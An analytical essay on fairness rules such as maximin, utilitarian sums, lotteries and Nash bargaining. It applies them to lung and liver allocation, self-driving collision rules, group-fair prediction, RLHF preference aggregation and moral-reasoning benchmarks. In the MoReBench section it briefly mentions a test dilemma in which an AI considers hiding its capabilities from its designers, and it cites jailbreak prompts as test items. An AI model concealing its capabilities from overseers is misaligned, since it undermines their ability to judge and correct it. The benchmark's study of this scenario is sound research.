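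The parties in such a calculation can also be regions. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so in principle every region could gain. But a utilitarian policy that treats all patients equally can send so many organs out of regions with many donors that those regions would do better on their own. A rule that protects these regions may keep them in the scheme, but the patients it protects could be better off than patients elsewhere.

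### When the good cannot be divided

Two patients can't take turns using one heart, as groups can with a machine. If the patients' claims are equal, a lottery may be the only way to treat them equally.

Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi used a case like this. Suppose two patients, R and S, need the same organ and are alike in every relevant respect. A hospital can give the organ to R or toss a coin. Exactly one patient survives either way, and either death would be equally bad. Harsanyi's axioms imply that the moral observer must be indifferent between the two procedures. If heads saves R and tails saves S, giving R the organ on tails as well replaces one outcome with an equally good one, so by the axioms it can't make the procedure worse. Diamond thought it does make the procedure worse, because S no longer has a chance.

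A third procedure shows that equal chances differ from equal outcomes. Suppose a single batch of medicine is enough for both patients, but has a 50% chance of working for both and a 50% chance of working for neither. In the table, survival counts as 1 and death as 0.

| Procedure | Expected survivors | Lower of the two survival chances | Average level of the worse-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the organ to R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
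| Toss a coin for the organ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give both the medicine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian sum ranks all three options equally. The coin toss and the medicine both give R and S equal chances, but only the medicine also gives them equal outcomes, at the risk that both die. A program that applies maximin to expected levels ranks the toss and the medicine equally, while one that applies it to final outcomes ranks the medicine above the toss and the toss no higher than picking R. With only one organ, the medicine isn't available, so the first program would toss a coin and the second could pick R without a toss.

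A common objection to Diamond is that his reasoning never lets anyone act on the result of a coin toss. Once the coin has landed heads, the hospital again faces a choice between giving the organ to R and tossing a coin, and the toss still looks fairer. Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. After she tosses a coin, the child who loses can't demand another toss, because he has had his chance. This seems right, but it makes the fair choice depend on what happened earlier. A program would have to record that a lottery took place, just as an agent that gives out goods over time has to remember who has already received them.

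Most patients' claims are not equal. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and that a lottery can partly substitute for this when the good is indivisible. For the liver patients P and Q, an even lottery would give an expected total of 7.5 years, a quarter less than giving the liver to Q. It would still leave P with only 1.5 expected years and Q with 6. Giving P a 91% chance would make the lower expectation as high as possible, at about 2.7 years for each patient, but would reduce the expected total to about 5.5. Hospitals have used unequal lotteries. In 2020, when the COVID-19 drug remdesivir was scarce, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center ran one that gave better odds to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

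The lung score contains no lottery. A candidate with 36.71 points receives the offer before one with 36.70, even though the survival predictions behind those numbers can't be accurate to a hundredth of a point. A lottery among candidates with nearly equal scores would reduce total benefit only slightly, and it would give the second candidate a real chance instead of ranking the two by prediction noise. Its main drawback is that staff who already skip candidates on the list could use the added uncertainty to hide it.

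### A maximin rule for collisions

In *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben proposes a rule for a self-driving car that can't avoid endangering someone. For each possible manoeuvre, the car estimates every affected person's probability of survival. It then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest, breaking ties by comparing the next-lowest probabilities, as in leximin. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they would be passengers or pedestrians.

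Geoff Keeling objects in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that the rule gives undue weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose the car can brake or swerve, with these survival chances for six people:

| Manoeuvre | One person | Each of five others | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10% | 99% | 5.05 |
| Swerve | 11% | 12% | 0.71 |

Leben's rule requires the car to swerve, which improves one person's chances of survival by a single percentage point and will probably kill four or five others. This is a harsher form of Harsanyi's antibiotic objection, and Rawls's reply to that objection does not apply here, because nothing about road traffic rules out such choices. Leben could accept this result as a consequence of treating each person's complaint separately, but it is hard to believe that the six people would all choose this rule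 before knowing which of them they would be. Without that knowledge, each would have an 84% chance of survival if the car brakes and a 12% chance if it swerves.

The rule can also be bad for the worst-off themselves if the car does not randomise between manoeuvres. Suppose it must hit one of two pedestrians, and the one it misses is safe. The first would have a 30% chance of surviving a collision and the second a 31% chance. Under the rule, the car always hits the second pedestrian, who then has a 31% chance of survival. A coin toss would give both at least a 65% chance. So someone who cares about the lowest chance of survival has a strong reason to let the car randomise, and Diamond's point applies to collisions as well as organs.

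In Patrick Lin's example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so Leben's maximin rule has the car hit that rider, which in effect penalises people for protecting themselves. But a car that minimises expected deaths would make the same choice, so the example doesn't favour utilitarianism over maximin. It shows that designers should compare rules by their effects over time, including their effect on who buys a helmet, instead of judging each collision alone.

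Leben treats whoever is in the most danger for a few seconds as the worst-off person. That person may be a banker on a bicycle, while the people in the other lane are cleaners. Being in danger doesn't make the banker one of Rawls's least advantaged, even though Leben can rightly reply that staying alive is a condition for enjoying any primary good. The same problem applies to the lung score, since P may be the richest person on the waiting list.

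### The worst-served group in prediction

Lung scores and collision rules both rely on predictions, which may be less accurate for some groups than for others. If the survival model predicts that P will live 100 days without a transplant when the true figure is 60, P wrongly falls behind Q. Engineers usually train such models to minimise average error, which can make predictions for a small group very inaccurate.

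*Minimax Group Fairness* (2021), by Emily Diana, Wesley Gill and colleagues, studies minimising the error of the group with the highest error, rather than requiring equal error for all groups. This is maximin applied to accuracy. If a model is wrong about 10% of one group and 20% of another, and nobody can improve the second figure, a designer can achieve equality only by making the first group's predictions worse. Minimax fairness never requires this, but it doesn't rule it out either, since the highest error is 20% in both cases. To rule it out, a designer needs a tie-breaker such as leximin.

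Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the idea in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could achieve a low average error by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair. The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that assigns a weight to each of four groups (blond or not, male or female) and raises the weights of the groups with the highest error during training.

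| Goal of training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Lowest error of the worst-served group | 93.5% | 86.7% |

The minimax method improved the worst group's accuracy by 49 percentage points and lowered the average by only about two. This gain depended on a strong penalty, applied to both networks in the table, that stopped them from memorising the training images. With only the standard, weaker penalty, the worst group's accuracy was 41.1% under both methods. A large network can fit nearly every training image, including those of blond men, so no group appears to have a high error rate during training. The errors appear only on new images, after the method can no longer correct for them.

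A small increase in average error on one task also doesn't guarantee a small increase on others. Outcomes for some groups are hard to predict for reasons that no training method can remove, such as missing medical records. Strict minimax would let the error of every other group rise from 5% to 29% to reduce the worst group's error from 30% to 29.9%. Diana and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that avoids this extreme trade-off by minimising average error while keeping every group's error below a limit, which someone has to choose.

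The worst-served group in Sagawa's experiment was blond male celebrities, who are not among society's least advantaged. High error and social disadvantage may coincide, for example when a hospital has little data about poor patients, but the calculation doesn't measure disadvantage, and it treats all errors alike. Suppose a lending model is wrong about 12% of consultants and 10% of cleaners. Minimax training would prioritize reducing the consultants' error rate, though a mistaken refusal probably harms a cleaner more. A designer could define the groups by income and wealth and measure the harm that errors cause. This would bring the method closer to Rawls's concerns, but a lender's errors would still account for only a small part of how institutions shape cleaners' prospects in life.

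### What the lung weights express

The weights in the lung score represent how much each factor matters, not how likely a moral theory is to be correct. They resemble credences in being positive and adding up to 100, but each credence belongs to a theory that can rank the candidates by itself. If the 4.72 for past donors were a credence, OPTN would have to give about a 5% chance to a theory on which only past organ donation matters, and nobody believes such a theory. The donors' points reflect the view that past donation matters somewhat, and a person can be completely certain of that.

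OPTN recently changed the weights to shorten the distances lungs travel, hoping that organ procurement staff would then skip fewer candidates. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), its lung committee looked at simulations of several distance curves and weights. In them, the option that later became policy reduced the median distance by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and transplant rates fell slightly for children and perhaps for the shortest candidates. A government representative called the estimates partly speculative because they used data from 2024, when about 15% of lungs went to someone out of sequence.

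Twelve committee members recommended leaving the score unchanged while they monitored the situation. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose a weight of 15 with the steeper curve, and three abstained. The board adopted that option three days later by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). Simulations had linked weights above 15 to more deaths on the waiting list.

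The board changed the weights the way people negotiate a policy. It needed five points for efficiency, so it reduced all the other weights proportionally. Nobody had found a new argument that urgency matters less, and if the weights had been credences, evidence about how staff handle offers would not have justified changing them.

In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha argues that the board gave up equity to solve an operational problem and should restore the old weights. If the board insists on 15 points for efficiency, he would take all five extra points from children's priority, which had 20. The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent. Public comment ended on 3 July 2026 (OPTN, 2026), and the Lung Transplant Foundation is campaigning against the change (*Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation*, 2026).

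A negotiated score has advantages for a public service because people with different moral views can accept it, candidates can work out their own points, and a board can revise it by vote. But once the committee has added urgency, benefit and efficiency together, the program no longer contains separate moral theories, so it can't represent uncertainty between them. If a philosopher produced a decisive objection to maximin, the committee couldn't tell from the score which of the eight weights to change, or by how much.

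## When people disagree: averaging preferences, protecting the worst-served and choosing behind a veil

The lung committee debated its weights in meetings and then voted. Companies that train chatbots combine the views of many people less visibly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use the pooled choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

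The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks answer X over answer Y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's score minus Y's. Equal scores imply a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 implies 73%. The scores would measure people's tastes if everyone had the same tastes and made occasional mistakes, but the model treats real disagreement as mistakes too.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

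In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

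Suppose 90% of users are well off, 10% are poor, and there are three possible answers to a question about paying for college. The table shows how useful each answer is to each group, on a scale assumed to be the same for everyone.

| Answer | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grant out | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mention it in one line | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.915 | 0.6 |
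| Explain it fully | 0.7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.7 |

A utilitarian would choose the one-line mention, and a defender of maximin would choose the full explanation. But if all annotators pick the answer that is more useful to them, leaving the grant out wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the other two options. The reward model then gives it the highest score, about 1.63, compared with about 0 and −1.63 for the others.

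Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, here the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The three answers have Borda counts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

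MacAskill and colleagues recommend the same rule for moral theories that only rank options, but here the rankings come from people. If two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, the larger group's favourite wins, even if that group only slightly prefers it.

The next stage of training can enlarge the majority's advantage. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives an answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(k × score), and a weaker penalty for change makes k larger. If the original chatbot gave the three answers equally often, the trained one leaves the grant out 81% of the time when k = 1 and 99% of the time when k = 3.

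Adding a paraphrase of one answer can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y, so X scores higher. Someone then adds Z, a slightly clumsier version of Y. Everyone prefers Y to Z, but the 55% prefer X to both, while the other 45% prefer both to X. Y now wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average and X still wins 55%, so Y scores higher. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones, though someone must then decide how to measure similarity.

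Real reward models can fail in a more basic way because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The Borda count by itself never does this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every objective for learning from preferences is in effect a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers intended it.

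### How far the result can fall from the best average

The reward model ranks answers by average usefulness if people's opinions vary around each answer's average independently and in the same way. In the grant example they don't, because the two groups are far apart on leaving the grant out and fairly close on the one-line mention. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

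Inconsistent annotators make the task easier. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model with d equal to β times the difference in usefulness, so that a higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 1, well-off annotators choose leaving the grant out over the one-line mention only 51% of the time, while poor annotators choose the one-line mention 65% of the time. The one-line mention narrowly wins overall and gets the highest score. At β = 10, the figures are 62% and almost 100%, and leaving the grant out gets the highest score. When β is low, people who hardly care choose almost at random, so the data contain some information about how much each group cares. Much of that information disappears as choices become more consistent.

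In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). They prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number if there is no limit on how far training may change the chatbot.

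| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The lower limit comes from populations like this one. At β = 10, about 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits evenly, as if everyone were indifferent, so no method can find the special answer, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

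These are worst cases. In the grant example at β = 10, the best average is only 1.7% higher than the one leaving the grant out gives. But the guarantees become much weaker when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it does in practice. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, because the reward model may fit frequently compared answers well and rare ones badly. If the original chatbot mostly produces the rare ones, training will rely on unreliable scores.

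Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash bargaining rule, achieves the lowest possible distortion even with this limit. It trains the chatbot to do as well as possible against every rival chatbot in direct comparisons, instead of using the single score. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses among the three at random. But if one answer beats each of the others, it always gives that answer, so in the grant example at β = 10 it leaves the grant out every time. Its guarantee applies to the average, which can be high even when the minority gets nothing.

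Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain the same bias in terms of individual influence. Under some assumptions about the data, RLHF weights people's preferences by the variance of their choices, so it discounts anyone who chooses consistently. In their example, 70% of people mildly prefer an option, with a utility gap of 1, and 30% hate it. RLHF favours the option however strongly the 30% feel. But if the mild supporters made up 68% instead of 70%, the option would lose. The opponents' influence is therefore capped, as in an ordinary vote, and Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit.

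For each pair of answers, the proposed remedy uses only which one wins more than half of their comparisons. This recovers the average ranking if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations based on "digital twins" of real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help the poor students, because a population with 90% on one side and 10% far away on the other is not symmetric, and the method would again favor the majority.

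### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of annotators. To sort people into groups without labels showing who belongs where, the program starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to increase that reward.

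In their larger experiment, the researchers used a language model with seven billion parameters and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

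The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. The table shows each chatbot's average win rate across three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the second group than the chatbot trained on lopsided data, without doing worse for the first. But its reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where the second group's advantage shrinks from 12 points to four. Each pair of groups had only 50 test prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. GPT-4 also supplied both the preferences and the verdicts. The experiment shows that the method can work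 on two artificial groups with distinct tastes, but it provides little evidence about real populations, whose members don't divide so neatly.

A deeper problem is deciding which group is worst off. Pairwise choices reveal only the differences between a group's scores, so adding or subtracting the same constant from all of that group's scores fits the data equally well. Suppose the program subtracts 0.8 from all the majority's scores in the grant example. They become 0.2, 0.15 and −0.1, and maximin now selects the one-line mention instead of the full explanation, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Using maximin therefore requires a way to compare different people's levels of wellbeing, which pairwise choices don't provide.

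Maximin also ignores the size of the groups. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population gets the same protection as one that makes up a third. This is attractive if the small group needs financial aid, but less so if its members prefer insulting responses. A designer could exclude some preferences from the calculation, but that requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the annotators' choices. In practice, according to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

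### Between the average and the minimum

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares three objectives for several parties with different preferences: the average of their utilities, the lowest utility, and the product of their utilities, which the Nash bargaining rule maximizes. In its model, all three can be learned at the same statistical rate, so the choice between them is moral rather than technical.

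Whoever decides whether the product counts groups or people influences which option is chosen. If each group in the grant example counts once, the products are 0, 0.57 and 0.70, and the full explanation has the highest product. If there are nine well-off users and one poor user and each person counts once, the products are 0, 0.38 and 0.04, and the one-line mention has the highest product.

Such rules also need better data than pooled comparisons provide. If half the annotators choose each answer, they may all be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. A rule that accounts for inequality must distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to do this, but two can be, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

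Another approach is to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. With a floor of 0.5 for the minority, the grant chatbot would always give the one-line mention. With a floor of 0.7, it would give the full explanation a quarter of the time, and the average would fall from 0.915 to about 0.87. The paper measures each person's welfare relative to what they would get, on average, if one of the available options were chosen at random. This gives the scale a zero, but using random choice as the baseline needs to be justified, as the disagreement point does in bargaining.

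Wojtowicz and colleagues also study rules that give people no reason to misstate their preferences. RLHF is not such a rule, because people can gain under the Borda count by exaggerating. Picking a person at random and following her wishes removes the incentive to misstate preferences and gives everyone an equal chance, but it does little to protect the worst-served. In the grant example, the chatbot would explain the grant fully 10% of the time and otherwise leave it out, so a poor student's expected utility would be only 0.1.

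The same choice arises before training, when a developer decides whose feedback to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI's predictions for the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than others. The paper's method selects the human labels that most increase a welfare score based on how accurately the data represent each person's preferences. The score uses the same family of formulas as alpha-fairness, so one parameter moves it from the average towards maximin.

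In experiments with profiles of imagined people, buying 20% of the labels closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on all the true labels. Accuracy is easier than wellbeing to compare between people, so the maximin version is more meaningful here than in MaxMin-RLHF. But accurate labels only show the developer what people want, and the trained chatbot still has to settle conflicts between those people.

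Annotators can also apply different standards, even if they have the same values. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreak prompts tested (prompts written to trick a chatbot into causing harm). They then trained a model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores, and ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the spread. This reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking this way resembles maximin across standards, since an answer must score tolerably well on both standards to rank highly. Unlike a single score, the spread also shows that the standards conflict.

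### Choosing behind a veil

People may favour whichever of these rules benefits them. Well-off users of the college chatbot have a reason to support the pooled average, and poor users to support maximin. Rawls's veil of ignorance suggests having people choose a rule before they know which group they will be in.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, participants played a game in which each group member harvested trees from a separate field, some with many trees and others with few. They chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help mainly in the dense fields, to maximise the group's total harvest, or prioritise the worst-off members. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose behind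 the veil, without knowing.

Those behind the veil were consistently more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In a follow-up round, participants learned how the assistant would affect them and could choose again. Those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when switching would have benefited them. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their decisions. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the result.

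The finding about risk matters because Harsanyi used a similar device to reach the utilitarian sum. His defenders could say that participants behind the veil were just being cautious about ending up with a poor field. If attitudes to risk don't explain the choice, that reply is weaker, and Rawls's later view that the case for the worst-off rests on fairness is more plausible.

But the studies don't show that people accept maximin. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so a prioritarian could make the same choice as a defender of maximin. The game also didn't meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin. A small harvest in an online game is hardly an unacceptable outcome, and participants who knew the range of positions could easily treat them as equally likely. A better test would offer options like the three clinic plans, where A has the highest sum, B is best by maximin, and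 many people would probably choose C.

Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey ran a test closer to this in the 1980s. Groups of students agreed on a principle for distributing income before learning their own places in the distribution. Most groups chose to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose to make the floor as high as possible. With a floor of 4, the principle most groups chose selects clinic plan C.

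Other experiments have moved people towards utilitarianism. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people what they would want if they were equally likely to be anyone affected by a dilemma. Participants who did this exercise then made more utilitarian choices in the original dilemmas, including those involving scarce medical care and self-driving cars. This is what Harsanyi would predict for people who treat every position as equally likely.

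These results are compatible. The veil removes the temptation to favour oneself, and people's choices behind it depend on the options and on what they know about the probabilities. So the experiments support Rawls's veil as a way to make people more impartial, but they don't support his principles over Harsanyi's.

### Principles that people can share

Iason Gabriel, who also worked on the tree-harvesting studies, makes a broader case for such procedures in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory. People have long disagreed about ethics, and a developer who built a favourite theory into a widely used system would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel considers several ways to find shared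 principles, including the veil, methods from social choice theory, and an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. His main example of an overlapping consensus is human rights.

This gives population shares a better role than serving as credences, because most people can't accept a system that ignores a view held by 90% of the population.

The obvious objection is that fairness between people with different beliefs is itself a moral idea. Someone who is sure that one theory is correct may not see why other people's mistakes should limit what a machine does. Gabriel can answer that this person would also object if others imposed their theories on her. This is a good answer to someone who wants terms that others could accept, but a convinced utilitarian might want such terms only when they lead to better results. So the proposal reduces the need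 to agree on a complete theory but still requires moral argument.

It also may not settle hard cases. People with very different views can agree that nobody should sell places on the liver waiting list and still disagree about whether P or Q comes first. They could agree on a procedure instead, but a vote, a veil and a bargain may produce different answers. Any agreement also depends on who takes part. Susan's chimpanzee can't endorse a principle, and neither can people who don't yet exist. A theory that gives them moral weight could lose out simply because they have no say.

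Moral uncertainty remains a problem even on Gabriel's approach, because a developer can be unsure which procedure is fair, whose agreement it needs, or whether a widely shared principle is wrong. But Gabriel is right that a company choosing values for millions of strangers owes them more than its own best guess about ethics.

### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its chatbot Claude to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same humility as open empirical questions, and to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic favours the strands that emphasise cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people can accept. The instruction to stay uncertain is close to moral uncertainty as philosophers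 define it, while the preference for widely acceptable conduct is closer to Gabriel's approach.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, concentrates on what they should tell users. The February 2025 version says that a model answering an ethical question should generally present the relevant context and perspectives without taking a stance. The exception is critical questions, especially those about fundamental human rights violations, which the model should not present as mere matters of opinion. A model can follow this guidance without having credences in moral theories.

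Neither document assigns credences to moral theories or gives a formula for combining them. That is reasonable for a chatbot that discusses ethics, but a hospital that used the same model to rank patients would have to supply its own formula.

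## How well language models reason within a named ethical theory

Instead of supplying a formula, the hospital could tell the chatbot to reason as a utilitarian or as a Kantian. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about them. In one dilemma, an AI system considers hiding how capable its mental-health chatbots are so that its designers will be more willing to release them. One criterion is that the reasoning considers the system's obligations to patients in crisis. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. A score of 100 means the reasoning meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

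The experts wrote criteria for a separate set of 150 dilemmas, basing each dilemma's criteria on one of five theories, with 30 dilemmas per theory. The researchers told 14 models from 2025 which theory to use. They scored the final answers and the thinking traces, the notes a reasoning model writes before it answers.

| Theory | Its central question | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
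| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on the same rule, and does the act treat people as more than a means? | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | Which act has the best total consequences? | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Could anyone reasonably reject the principle behind the act? | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotle's virtue ethics | What would a person of good character do? | 58.0 | 73.5 |
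| Gauthier's contractarianism | What rules would self-interested people agree to in a bargain? | 56.7 | 68.8 |

Rawls's theory was not among the five. Scanlon's comes closest, because it depends on how strong a complaint each person could make against a principle. But a model could score well on Scanlon's theory without being able to apply maximin or identify liberty as Rawls's first priority.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on deontology and utilitarianism because academic writing discusses these theories most, or as a side effect of training. The differences may also come from the test. Each theory has its own 30 dilemmas and criteria, so the contractarian ones may be harder, and their statistical analysis adjusts for differences between models but not between dilemmas. The trace scores are also less reliable because companies often publish only summaries of their models'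 traces, which probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0 on its traces and 73.4 on its answers. Leaving out the three Gemini models raises all five trace averages but doesn't change their order.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, did the grading, and it was also one of the 14 models under test. On 7,176 grading decisions about the general dilemmas, it matched an expert's decisions about as well as a second expert did (77 against 75 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs to 100). So it seems reliable enough for deciding whether a text meets a criterion. (The paper's text and tables disagree about some averages for the general set, but not about the theory scores.)

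### Do the scores measure moral competence?

On the general dilemmas, the models averaged 55.0 for their traces and 72.3 for their answers. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues had experts write about 500 words of high-quality reasoning for each side of 30 cases, and these texts scored 53 for one side and 55 for the other. The models' traces were about as long as the experts' texts and scored about the same. The models' answers scored higher, but they were also longer, at nearly 5,000 characters on average, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion.

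Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the criteria lower the scores. They had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of the content of the experts' criteria, but its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 71.

They then checked the 11,450 public criteria against the benchmark's rule that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% as breaking the rule and proposed new wording for them, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed.

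| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

This is good evidence that narrow wording lowered the models' scores, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, finishes less than a point behind GPT-5.4. It seems more likely that the new criteria are so easy that mentioning the right topics is enough than that small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar concede that such criteria can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. They also cite a 2026 article in *Nature* by Julia Haas and colleagues, who argue that current tests often show moral performance without establishing competence.

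Zhu and Lazar didn't rescore the dilemmas about named theories. If the criteria for those dilemmas are equally narrow, the 2025 theory scores are too low, but it would still be unclear what they measure. In the clinic example, a model could mention every group, estimate each one's wellbeing correctly, and then wrongly recommend plan B on the basis of the utilitarian sum. Its answer would still meet most criteria that a utilitarian expert might write.

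### Rewording and contradiction

Someone who applies a theory competently should reach the same verdict when only the wording of a case changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026) tested how rewording affects verdicts, using 2,939 personal conflicts posted on Reddit for others to judge. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault, making 129,156 judgements of rewritten versions. The researchers also changed the instructions for 100 of the original posts.

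| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question three times) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt, the part of the input that a developer usually writes | 22.5% |
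| No instruction to judge | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than repeating the same question did. Moving the instructions changed far more, although it added no moral information. The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because models not asked for a verdict often gave practical advice, and another model had to infer a verdict from it. Four reasoning models were not much more consistent, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

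The prompts in this study didn't name an ethical theory, so a changed verdict could mean that the model had switched theories or that it had applied the same theory differently.

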